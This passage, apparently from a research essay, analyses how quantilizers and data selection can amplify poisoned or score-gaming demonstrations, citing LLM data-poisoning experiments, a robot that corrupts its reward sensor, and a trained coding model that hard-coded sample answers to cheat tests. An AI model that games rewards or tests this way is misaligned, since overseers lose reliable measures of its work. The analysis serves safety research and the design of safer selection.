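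General capability hardly changed in most of these runs, so someone who monitored only that would have missed the problem. On a standard knowledge test, the model that refused 94 per cent of harmless requests scored 73.0, against 73.2 for the clean model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, used a pool closer to human demonstrations. They mixed 1,900 records from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions and answers, with 100 harmful records, so 5 per cent of the pool was harmful. They then used DataMan, a quality-scoring model, to remove between 10 and 90 per cent of the pool.

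They planted different kinds of records in separate experiments. Some were openly harmful, and some came from suppliers who wrote them to score well. Others were ordinary-looking Dolly records that resemble harmful ones in a model's internal features and can weaken its safety training, even though nobody meant any harm by them. The table gives the number of planted records left after filtering in the Llama2-7B-Chat runs, with their share of the remaining pool in brackets. The shares are calculated as if each filter removed exactly its stated percentage.

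| Pool removed | Records left | Openly harmful | Ordinary-looking | Written to score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,800 | 30 (1.7%) | 95 (5.3%) | 100 (5.6%) |
| 30% | 1,400 | 6 (0.4%) | 88 (6.3%) | 100 (7.1%) |
| 50% | 1,000 | 6 (0.6%) | 88 (8.8%) | 100 (10%) |
| 70% | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 88 (14.7%) | 91 (15.2%) |
| 90% | 200 | 0 (0%) | 32 (16%) | 91 (45.5%) |

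Selection worked well against open harm. Removing the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the pool got rid of 70 of the 100 openly harmful records, and the strictest filter removed them all. Even here, the harmful share didn't fall steadily. Six harmful records survived both the 30 and the 70 per cent filters, and their share more than doubled from one to the other because the stricter filter removed more of the benign records.

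With a different selector and dataset, Li and colleagues found that the share of openly harmful records could rise as filtering got stricter, because the selector removed benign records faster than harmful ones. The number of harmful records still fell, which helps a developer who cares about the total, but a quantilizer's risk depends on the share.

The records written to score well had an amplification factor of 9.1 at the strictest setting, close to the ceiling of 10. The share of ordinary-looking records also more than tripled, which is more surprising because nobody had adapted them to the selector. Records can therefore be amplified even when nobody writes them to score well, but the size of this effect is uncertain. A second set of ordinary-looking records reached a factor of 3.9 in the runs for Llama2-7B-Chat and only 1.2 in those for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

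Filtering changed the models' answers less consistently than it changed the share of harmful records. Li and colleagues rated answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. When the harmful records were written to score well, the strictest filter raised Llama2-7B-Chat's average rating from 2.55 to 3.30. Two other models already had high ratings before filtering, and these barely changed, from 3.94 to 4.01 and from 3.42 to 3.43, even though the harmful share had risen about ninefold. If a quantilizer acted on the selected records directly, a ninefold rise in the harmful share would make a harmful action nine times as likely.

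### What separates amplification from dilution

In these experiments, harmful records cleared the cutoff more often than benign ones mainly when the harm didn't reduce the quality that the score measured. DataMan gave openly harmful answers lower scores, so selection reduced their share of the data. The pinball trick, by contrast, raises its proxy score because trapping the ball is a way to score points.

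Amplification depends on which harm is paired with which score, so a designer can't conclude that a proxy is safe by testing it against only one kind of misconduct. Ren and colleagues therefore propose combining two selectors.

Amplification also depends on what the demonstrators know about the score. Malicious contributors who can estimate how their work will rank can turn dilution into strong amplification, or at least remove most of the dilution, as happened with the refusal records under DEITA. Employees whose pay depends on the proxy have much the same knowledge. Recordings of people who never saw the score, or had no reason to care about it, should be less prone to amplification, but the ordinary-looking Dolly records are a reason not to rely on this.

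The size of q then determines whether a weakness in the score has any effect. In the bell-curve example, quantilizing with the same proxy and demonstrators diluted harmful demonstrations at q = 50 per cent and amplified them at q = 0.14 per cent. Ren and colleagues found that factors fell steadily as the budget grew from 10 to 40 per cent, but with small reversals between 2 and 10 per cent, where a few records could change the result. Evidence from mild selection is therefore a poor guide to strong selection, and a quantilizer with a small q operates in the range where measurements are least stable.

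A designer can check some of this before building anything. Ren and colleagues measured what share of labelled harmful records scored above the cutoff for the top 15 per cent of clean ones. Across six combinations of payload and selector, the share was at least 59.6 per cent where selection amplified the harm and at most 0.8 per cent where it diluted it. They found this a sharper indicator than the difference in average scores. But the wide gap between the two groups is partly due to the choice of combinations. DEITA's factor of 0.93 for refusals was not among the six, and its survival rate of about 14 per cent suggests it would have fallen between the two groups.

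*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a similar audit of the upper tail for best-of-N, and rescaling the score doesn't change its result. This audit also needs labelled outcomes, and random sampling is an inefficient way to get them. Only about ten of 1,000 randomly drawn demonstrations will come from the top 1 per cent, so a designer auditing a 0.01-quantilizer has to label demonstrations from above the cutoff. Someone also has to recognize the harm. When Li and colleagues ran an automatic safety classifier on their planted records, it flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful ones but only 7 of the 100 that suppliers had rewritten from harmful originals to score well.

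## What contamination rate makes the cost bound useless?

Taylor's cost bound holds whether or not anyone knows which actions do harm, so it still applies when a designer can't recognize every harmful demonstration in the record. But contamination raises the limit on hidden cost, and beyond a certain rate the limit is too high to rule anything out.

### The proof in three lines

Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and h(a) its hidden cost. The proof that Carey gives rests on the cap derived earlier, that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. When hidden costs are never negative, it comes down to three lines:

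1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
2. Since h(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality: Q(a)·h(a) ≤ D(a)·h(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions gives the expected hidden cost on each side: E_Q[h] ≤ E_D[h]/q.

If the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k, the quantilizer's average is therefore at most k/q.

The limit doesn't depend on the proxy reward, so it is the same whether the ranking puts harmful actions at the top or the bottom. The expected cost is the limit, E_D[h]/q, multiplied by the share of the base distribution's hidden cost above the cutoff. If the selected actions carry 30 per cent of the hidden cost in the record, the expected cost is 30 per cent of the limit. At the support desk, the tickets closed unread carried all of the hidden cost and ranked first, so both quantilizers reached their limits exactly.

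### Taylor's imaginary opponent

Taylor also interprets the quantilizer as the best reply to an opponent. The designer knows only that, under the base distribution, the proxy reward differs from an action's true value by at most k on average. The agent commits to a probability for each action, and the opponent then chooses the true values that are worst for the agent. Making an action better than its proxy reward would only help the agent, so the opponent uses all of k for hidden costs.

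The opponent can assign the largest costs to rare actions. Each unit of cost on an action a uses up D(a) of the allowance k, so the opponent can give that action a cost of k/D(a). If the agent takes it with probability Q(a), the expected damage is k·Q(a)/D(a). The opponent therefore targets the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor.

Suppose k is 1 and a maximizer always takes an action that people take one time in a million. The opponent can make that action do a million units of damage, but the expected damage from a 0.01-quantilizer can't exceed 100, whichever action the opponent picks.

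In Taylor's version the agent may also do nothing, which has a value of zero. Acting is then better only if the average proxy reward of the selected actions exceeds k/q. With k = 1 and q = 1 per cent, that threshold is 100.

The opponent is a mathematical device, but a fraudster who knows how a company scores its staff can produce much the same result.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

Contamination can make the guarantee useless in four ways, and the theorem remains correct in all of them.

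The designer may have assumed the wrong k. Suppose a company believes that the payments its clerks approve have an average hidden cost of $1. That is true of honest payments, but one payment in 1,000 is a fraud that costs $5,000. If a fraction ε of demonstrations are harmful and each costs H, the true average is (1 − ε)k + εH, or about $6 here. The limit for a 0.01-quantilizer is then about $600 per payment, instead of the $100 the company expected. In general, harmful demonstrations add roughly εH to the base cost and εH/q to the limit. Someone who estimated k from 300 randomly chosen payments would have about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no fraud.

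The guarantee also becomes useless when the fraction of demonstrations that are harmful, ε, is at least as large as the selected fraction, q. If harmful actions have a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of harm, and its upper bound is ε/q. Once ε reaches q, that bound is at least 100 per cent, which any agent satisfies.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, applies this formula to an assistant that selects from its user's own behaviour and ranks plans by the user's estimate of their success. A plan could corrupt that estimate, for instance by manipulating the user. If the user's ordinary behaviour leads to corruption with probability ε, the assistant's behaviour does so with probability at most ε/q. When asked whether the selection should contain more than twice as many actions as the designer expects to be corrupt, Kosoy replied that it should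 probably contain many more than that. A selection exactly twice as large as the corrupt share limits the probability of corruption to 50 per cent, and one 100 times as large limits it to 1 per cent.

An agent may be harmless even when the cost bound guarantees nothing. The IFD selector discarded every insecure-code record that Ren and colleagues planted, so a 0.01-quantilizer that ranked that pool by the same score would select none of them, though the designer could not learn this from the cost bound.

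A small probability of harm can still be unacceptable if each harmful action is expensive. Let τ be the largest expected hidden cost per action that the designer will tolerate, and suppose for now that benign demonstrations have no hidden cost. The limit εH/q stays within τ only if

ε ≤ qτ/H

The table gives the highest acceptable contamination rate for different values of H, written as multiples of τ.

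| Selected fraction q | H = 10τ | H = 100τ | H = 10,000τ | H = 1,000,000τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The column for H = 100τ applies to a company that tolerates an average loss of $10 per payment and loses $1,000 to each fraud. The company can imitate its clerks if at most one payment in 100 is fraudulent, but it can use a 0.01-quantilizer only if at most one in 10,000 is.

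If benign demonstrations also have an average hidden cost of k, the acceptable contamination rate falls to (qτ − k)/(H − k). For the company's 0.01-quantilizer, qτ is ten cents, so if honest payments cause more than ten cents of unseen harm on average, the guarantee fails even if the record contains no fraud.

The limits in the table assume that every harmful demonstration clears the cutoff. If only a known fraction S_h does, and the benign demonstrations are harmless, the acceptable contamination rate rises to qτ/(S_h·H). A survival rate of 3 per cent, as for false facts under AlpaGasus, would allow about 33 times as much contamination. But a measured survival rate applies only to the kind of harm that was measured.

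If the harm H has no upper limit, no positive contamination rate ε is acceptable, because any harm greater than qτ/ε breaks the guarantee. Plain imitation, where q = 1, has the same weakness for any harm greater than τ/ε.

Taylor's theorem doesn't require a separate limit on the cost of each action, because a limit on the average cost implies one. If the average hidden cost is at most k, an action with base probability D(a) can't cost more than k/D(a). A designer who knows only that harmful demonstrations are rare has no limit on the average, and so needs a separate limit on how bad those demonstrations can be. A company can sometimes create one, for instance by refusing all payments above a certain size. Setting a limit is much harder for a trading agent that could cause a market crash.

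### When benefits hide the harm

The proof fails at its second line if some hidden effects are good, because a good effect is a negative cost, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. MIRI reports a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Large benefits and harms can then cancel out across the demonstrations, but a quantilizer may keep most of the harms and lose the benefits.

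Carey extends the theorem to hidden benefits of limited size. He uses a hidden reward, which is positive for benefits that the proxy misses and negative for harms. Suppose no action has a hidden reward above c, and the demonstrations average at least −k. The amount by which an action falls short of c is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to that shortfall. Its average is at most c + k in the demonstrations and therefore at most (c + k)/q for the quantilizer. Subtracting this from c gives the lowest possible average hidden reward:

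−k/q − (1 − q)c/q

This is Taylor's original bound when c = 0. If c is above zero, the guarantee gets worse as q falls, even if k is zero.

For example, suppose 99 per cent of demonstrations have a hidden reward of 1, perhaps because courteous service brings in goodwill that nobody measures. The remaining 1 per cent are harmful and cost 99 each. The average hidden reward is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so k is zero. If the harmful demonstrations have the highest proxy rewards, selection gives these results:

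| Selected fraction q | Harmful share of the selection | Average hidden reward | Carey's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | −1 | −1 |
| 10% | 10% | −9 | −9 |
| 5% | 20% | −19 | −19 |
| 1% | 100% | −99 | −99 |

The quantilizer hits the limit exactly at every q in the table, because each demonstration that selection removes had the full hidden benefit of 1. A designer who checked only the staff's overall results would find that hidden effects balanced out. With k = 0, Taylor's original formula would then suggest that a quantilizer does no hidden harm at any q.

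One remedy is to add up the harms without subtracting any benefits. The harms in this example average 0.99 per demonstration, so Taylor's bound correctly limits the average hidden harm at q = 1 per cent to 99. However, this average can't be calculated from aggregate results, such as a department's profits. Someone has to find the harmful demonstrations and estimate the harm from each.

If hidden benefits have no limit, a quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee. Carey proves that when hidden rewards can take any value, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy must take at least one action more often than the demonstrators do and at least one less often. Suppose the more frequent action carries a large harm and the less frequent one a large benefit, in amounts that cancel out under the base distribution, so the demonstrations still look fine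 on average. The new strategy incurs more of the harm and gets less of the benefit, so its expected loss grows without limit as the two amounts increase.

The table below shows the lowest average hidden reward each kind of agent can get when the demonstrations average at least −k. The maximizer can also take actions that no demonstrator took.

| Possible hidden rewards | Imitator | Quantilizer with q below 1 | Maximizer |
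|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | −k | −k/q | No limit |
| Never above c | −k | −k/q − (1 − q)c/q | No limit |
| Never below −H, with unlimited benefits | −k | −H | −H |
| Any value | −k | No limit | No limit |

Quantilizing gives the best guarantee only in the first two rows. In the third, a maximizer has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer but earns a higher proxy reward, so Carey concludes that the designer should either maximize or imitate. He considers the last row the realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, because an action's distant effects could be very good or very bad. The cost bound is therefore more credible for a narrow task where an action can go badly wrong but can't go much better than expected.

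### A cutoff for corrupt rewards

When harm has a known maximum, a designer can calculate which cutoff gives the best guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) does this for agents that sometimes receive a false reward. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper calls such a state corrupt. True and reported rewards both lie between 0 and 1, so a corrupt state can reduce the true reward by at most 1.

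Everitt and colleagues' quantilizer visits every state, lists those with a reported reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. It uses no human demonstrations, but the arithmetic is similar. If a share ε of all states is corrupt and the list contains a share q of all states, the agent settles in a corrupt state with probability at most ε/q. Everitt and colleagues call their bound "vacuous" once there are at least as many corrupt states as listed ones.

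The result depends on good states being common. Everitt and colleagues assume that, for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more, so at least a tenth have 0.9 or more. Raising the cutoff δ leaves better uncorrupted states on the list but shortens it, so corrupt states can make up more of it. The best balance is at δ = 1 − √ε, where the guaranteed size of the list is q = √ε. The agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour is then at most 1 − (1 − √ε)².

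| Share of corrupt states ε | Best selected fraction q | Limit on the chance of a corrupt state | Limit on the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 32% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 0.02 |

A hundredfold reduction in contamination therefore justifies only a tenfold reduction in q. Selection should also be weaker when the harm is more serious. If the cost of a corrupt state were H instead of at most 1, the same calculation would give q = √(εH). With ε = 0.1 per cent and H = 100, q would be 32 per cent. Once εH reaches 1, q is 100 per cent, which means no selection.

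Everitt and colleagues also tested the idea on a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one or more goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The second column shows what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. The last column is for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

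| Goal tiles | Even choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

All the quantilizers earned more than Q-learning, which spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, their results were roughly what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, the stricter cutoffs did far worse. The theory doesn't explain this, since all three cutoffs allow exactly the same tiles, so the cause is probably how the agents explored or learned. The grid also violates the assumption that good states are common. Results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent picks a single tile and stays on it.

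Counting the good options correctly is harder outside a grid. Everitt and colleagues point out that many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing among them at random gives no protection. In a record of human behaviour, ε must therefore include every demonstration that uses an exploit, however different they look.

### When does a smaller q still pay?

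A designer may accept some extra harm in return for better work. Suppose again that only harmful demonstrations have a hidden cost. The limit on hidden cost is εH for an imitator and εH/q for a quantilizer, so selection adds up to

εH(1/q − 1)

In the worst case, selection pays only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than this.

The next table applies this to the support desk. It subtracts the expected hidden cost from the average number of tickets closed per hour, with both in the same unit. H is the cost of closing a ticket unread.

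| Selected fraction q | Closed per hour | Net value if H = 40 | Net value if H = 100 | Net value if H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| 1% | 30 | −10 | −70 | −170 |

Of these four values, the best q is 10 per cent if H is 40, 50 per cent if H is 100, and 100 per cent if H is 200. The q in the last row would be best only if H were below 21. But H, the hidden cost, has to include any false credit as well as the damage. The score credits the tactic with 30 tickets per hour, so if closing a ticket unread achieves nothing, H is at least 30 even without counting the annoyed customers.

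The proxy reward usually rises much more slowly than 1/q. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the top 10 per cent average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 per cent about 2.67, and the top 0.1 per cent about 3.37. Moving from 10 to 1 per cent gains 0.91 standard deviations and adds up to 90εH in hidden cost, so it is worthwhile in the worst case only if εH is below about 0.01 standard deviations. Moving from 1 to 0.1 per cent gains 0.70 and adds up to 900εH, so εH must be below about 0.0008. Each tenfold reduction in q therefore requires εH to be more than ten times smaller, through either a lower contamination rate or milder harm.

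These are worst-case figures. If the survival rate S_h is known, the change in hidden cost is εH(S_h/q − 1), which is negative when selection dilutes the harm. In that case, any increase in proxy reward makes stronger selection worthwhile.

Weaker selection can also keep most of the score. In the boat race from the opening section, circling for boosts earned only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues therefore speculate that a quantilizer could give up about a fifth of the score and choose at random from a large range of winning strategies.

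### How contaminated are real records?

To apply these thresholds, a designer has to know how often people act maliciously or exploit the score. A brief search found no audit from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often this happens in a dataset of human behaviour. Ren and colleagues and Li and colleagues chose how many harmful records to plant, so their experiments don't supply the rate either.

The nearest figure for demonstrations comes from robotics. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) puts contamination in typical real-world collections at perhaps 20 to 40 per cent. The paper gives this figure in its discussion of limitations and does not support it with measurements. The figure also refers to defective demonstrations rather than malicious ones. In the study itself, the defect was a gripper that released too early in a pick-and-place task.

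If the range is roughly right, Taylor's bound gives no useful limit on the frequency of such defects for any q below 20 per cent, and perhaps for any q below 40. Even plain imitation would reproduce them as often as they occur in the record. But dropping an object usually does little harm, and a score that rewards successful placement would rank the demonstration low. Fraud that scores well could be more dangerous even at a thousandth of that rate.

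*X-Coder* (2026), a paper on training language models for competitive programming, reports a manual inspection of 700 attempts by a trained model at 175 problems. Sixty attempts, or 8.6 per cent, contained some form of cheating. In 56 of them the program hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and in the other four it gave a constant or degenerate guess. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often people cheat.

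Hidden tests removed nearly all of the cheating. Only one of the 566 attempts that passed contained a cheating pattern, and that program also included a correct general solution. The share of attempts with a cheating pattern fell from 8.6 to 0.18 per cent, an amplification factor of about 0.02. A score based only on the sample cases would probably have passed most of the 56 programs that had the sample answers built in. With that score and the same contamination rate, cheating programs could fill the entire selection of any quantilizer with q below about 8 per cent.

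## What happens when the selection is repeated at every step?

Taylor's cost bound covers a single selection, but most useful tasks take many steps, so a designer has to decide whether the agent selects once, before it starts, or again at every step. With q = 10 per cent, an agent that selects once has an expected hidden cost for the whole task of at most 10 times the demonstrators'. If it selects at every step, some sequences of six actions can become a million times as likely as among the demonstrators.

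### One selection or many

An agent can select just once by ranking policies instead of actions. A policy specifies a response to every situation that may come up. The agent keeps the top fraction q of policies by expected proxy reward over the whole task, then draws one and follows it to the end. Carey treats his multi-step tasks this way, and his quantilizers learned from whole recorded runs. Everitt and colleagues also have their agent commit to one policy. In the general version of their design, each policy has its own set of high-scoring states, and the agent picks each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set.

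No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The chance of any outcome is an average over the policies that could produce it, so the same limit applies to outcomes, however long the task is.

An agent that selects at every step can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q each time. If every action in a sequence of T steps is above its cutoff, the probability of the sequence rises by a factor of up to (1/q)^T.

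For example, suppose a clerk makes six checks before releasing a payment and skips each one independently 10 per cent of the time. The proxy reward is speed, so skipping always ranks first. The clerk skips all six checks on one payment in a million. A quantilizer that selects at every step with q = 10 per cent skips every check on every payment. If it selected once among whole sequences with the same q, it would skip all six on one payment in 100,000.

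A participant in a forum discussion of quantilizers made the same point about stronger selection, arguing that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not a 99th-percentile policy. If the steps are independent, a person would have a 1 in 10^200 chance of producing such a chain. The agent soon reaches situations that no demonstrator was in. The participant didn't think this was necessarily bad, since curing cancer requires things that people don't normally do. But the usual guarantee no longer applies.

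### When the base distribution ignores the past

The ratio (1/q)^T overstates the danger when each harmful action does its damage separately. Suppose the base distribution is the same at every step, whatever the agent did before. Harmful actions then make up at most ε/q of the selection each time, and the chance of at least one harmful action in T independent steps is at most

1 − (1 − ε/q)^T

With ε = 0.01 per cent and q = 10 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent at each step and 9.5 per cent over 100 steps.

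| Steps | Imitator | Quantilizer selecting at every step | Limit for a quantilizer selecting once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |

By this measure, selecting at every step is no worse than selecting once, because the quantilizer's risk and the imitator's both grow with the length of the task. If the hidden harm from each step adds up, the expected total is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

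The payment checks show how this can fail. Clerks skip 0.6 checks per payment on average and the quantilizer skips six, exactly ten times as many. But skipping one check may do almost no harm, because the other five will catch most errors. The serious losses come when all six checks are missing, which happens a million times as often with the quantilizer as with the clerks.

### When the base distribution infers who is acting

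A learned base policy usually takes the past into account. When a language model continues a half-written letter, for instance, its output depends on what the first half suggests about the writer. This causes trouble when the model wrote the first half itself.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is. The model doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the expert never opened the wrong box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact.

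The hidden fact can also be the kind of person acting. Suppose one demonstrator in a million is malicious, and all of this person's actions score above the cutoff, while only about a tenth of an honest person's do. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent takes a high-scoring action at the first step. By Bayes' rule, the base policy should now assign a probability of one in 100,000 to the person being malicious, ten times the original figure. The second selection multiplies this probability by ten again.

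After t steps, the share can reach ε/q^t. The table compares this limit with a case where honest people take the same high-scoring actions exactly 10 per cent of the time at every step.

| Step | Limit on the malicious share, ε/q^t | Malicious share if honest people always clear the cutoff 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.0% |
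| 5 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 91% |

The limit is reached only if malicious actions displace honest ones as the malicious share grows. By the sixth step, malicious actions fill the whole selection. If honest and malicious people take the same high-scoring actions, the cutoff can't separate them, so certainty comes slightly later.

Self-delusion wouldn't cause this growth without selection. An imitator that misreads its own actions may drift towards the malicious type in a few runs, but it drifts away in the others, so the average share stays at one in a million. Selection pushes every run towards the malicious type, and the selected actions stay in the history, where they affect later steps.

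Reaching the limit requires that malicious actions always clear the cutoff, that the base policy updates fully on past actions, and that those actions don't reveal the malicious type too early. If the first malicious action were unmistakable, the agent would take it with probability one in 100,000 and then continue as the malicious type. In all other runs, the first action would show that the person was honest and the malicious share would fall to zero, so the overall risk would stay at one in 100,000. Compounding is therefore most dangerous with malicious people who look like top performers for several steps before they do any damage.

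Weaker selection delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. The next table gives the number of steps after which ε/q^t reaches 100 per cent.

| Selected fraction q | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 1 million | ε = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 132 | 197 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At q = 10 per cent, a contamination rate a thousand times lower buys only three more steps.

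The survival rate also matters more when the selection is repeated. If half of the malicious type's actions clear the cutoff, the share grows fivefold at each step and takes nine steps instead of six to reach 100 per cent. If only 5 per cent clear it, the share halves at each step, so repeating the selection makes the malicious type increasingly rare.

These figures were calculated from the stated assumptions, and nobody measured them on a real quantilizer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports an experiment on self-delusion, but without harmful demonstrators. The agent had to open a padlock with a 15-bit code, in which some bits were the same in every game and the rest were random. It learned from experts who knew the code and entered it correctly the first time. The agent set the fixed bits correctly and guessed the others, then continued as if it had opened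 the padlock. Further training on the model's own output reduced the problem. The experiment supports the idea that a model can misread its own actions, but it doesn't estimate how fast a quantilizer would drift towards a malicious type.

### Stopping the agent from learning from its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose that a model treat its own past actions as interventions, which means choices that carry no information about hidden facts. Let θ stand for the type of person, a for an action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. A model that only predicts what others do should update its belief about θ in proportion to

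P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

A model that chose the action itself should leave out the middle term:

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the observation depends only on the action and not on who took it, the malicious share stays at one in a million. As in the case where the past doesn't matter, the agent's chance of taking at least one harmful action in six steps is then at most about 6 in 100,000.

The remedy requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the demonstrators. Deleting past actions from the model's input isn't enough, because their effects may remain visible. At the support desk, for example, a suddenly empty queue suggests that someone has been closing tickets unread.

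Repeated selection can amplify score-seeking behavior even when the record contains no malicious demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives less weight to models with longer programs. For any such model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and pursues the highest score from then on. Both models make the same predictions about the record, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

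If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the score-seeking version always has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight, no matter how much data the imitator has seen. Under the assumptions that produce compounding, a quantilizer could raise a weight of 2^−Δ to certainty in about Δ/log₂(1/q) steps. With Δ = 100 and q = 10 per cent, that is 31 steps. The paper's theorem concerns KL regularization, so this extension to quantilizers is only arithmetic.

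Cohen and colleagues apply their KL limit to the agent's whole lifetime, and the divergences at each step add up. If a quantilizer selects at every step, the total can reach T·log(1/q) after T steps. With q = 10 per cent, this maximum is 2.3 after one step and 13.8 after six, which is the natural logarithm of a million. A limit that looks strict for one decision can therefore permit a very large change over a whole task.

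### What it costs to limit the whole sequence

A designer can select at every step and still keep the total ratio at 10, but only by selecting weakly. Over six steps, q⁶ must equal 0.1, so q is about 0.68 and the agent can discard only the worst 32 per cent of actions at each step. Over 100 steps, q must be about 0.98.

The table shows how this affects performance when the scores at each step are independent and follow the same bell curve. The gains are per step, in standard deviations above the demonstrators' average.

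| Method | Largest ratio over six steps | Gain per step, six steps | Gain per step, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% at every step | 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Keep the top 10% of whole sequences | 10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Select at every step, total ratio held at 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Selecting once gives better results than spreading the same total ratio across the steps, as Taylor's optimality result would predict. But the advantage of selecting once over imitation shrinks as the task gets longer, because good and bad steps largely cancel out in a long sequence. The best tenth of long sequences are therefore only slightly better per step than the rest.

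This may be part of what MIRI means when it reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". Taylor also considered a series of independent games in which both the rewards and the hidden costs add up. An agent can then select separately in each game, and the factor of 1/q still holds for the total cost, because no combination of actions adds extra harm.

### Quantilal control

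Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends this idea to tasks where one action affects what the agent can do next. The task is a finite set of states with known probabilities of moving between them. Each state has an unknown, nonnegative penalty, and the hidden cost of a history is a weighted average of the penalties along the way, with later steps usually counting for less. A reference policy, such as a model of human behaviour, replaces the base distribution. The designer assumes that this policy's expected hidden cost is at most η.

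For any policy, one can calculate how much of its time it spends in each state, using the same weights. Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, between the policy's share of time there and the reference policy's share. The quantilal policy maximizes

average proxy reward − ηM

The expected hidden cost over the whole history is at most ηM, just as an ordinary quantilizer's is at most k/q. If M is 10, the limit is ten times the cost assumed for the reference policy, regardless of how many steps the task takes.

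The factor doesn't compound, because the comparison is always with the reference policy acting alone from the beginning. An agent that selects at every step instead compares its options with what the base policy would do after the agent's own earlier selections, which may already have shifted the base policy towards a malicious type.

This protection depends on each penalty belonging to a single state. For the payment checks, the state has to record how many checks the agent has skipped. The share of its time that a policy with M = 10 spends in the state where all six checks are missing can then be at most ten times the clerks' share. If the state records only whether the agent skipped the latest check, the agent can skip all six without exceeding M = 10.

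Unlike ordinary quantilization, quantilal control has no simple description as a draw from the top fraction. But *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that the exact policy can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. That size can be enormous. A count of skipped checks needs only seven values, but if the harm depends on exactly which of 100 yes-or-no steps the agent took, recording every combination requires 2^100 states.

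## Is it better to clean the data before selection or after it?

Quantilal control and the ordinary cost bound both limit how far selection can multiply harm, but neither removes harmful demonstrations. To remove them, a designer can clean all the data before selection, or let the quantilizer select its top fraction and then inspect only that.

### One filter, three procedures

A filter's recall, ρ, is the share of harmful demonstrations it removes, and its false-removal rate, φ, is the share of benign demonstrations it removes. Suppose, as in the earlier worst case, that harmful demonstrations outscore all the others, so they are all selected if the selected fraction is large enough to hold them. Suppose also that the filter is equally likely to remove high-ranked and low-ranked harmful demonstrations.

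A designer who filters first is left with a share C of the original record:

C = ε(1 − ρ) + (1 − ε)(1 − φ)

The harmful part of this is ε(1 − ρ). Keeping the top fraction q of what remains gives

harmful share = ε(1 − ρ)/(qC)

or 100 per cent if the formula gives more than that.

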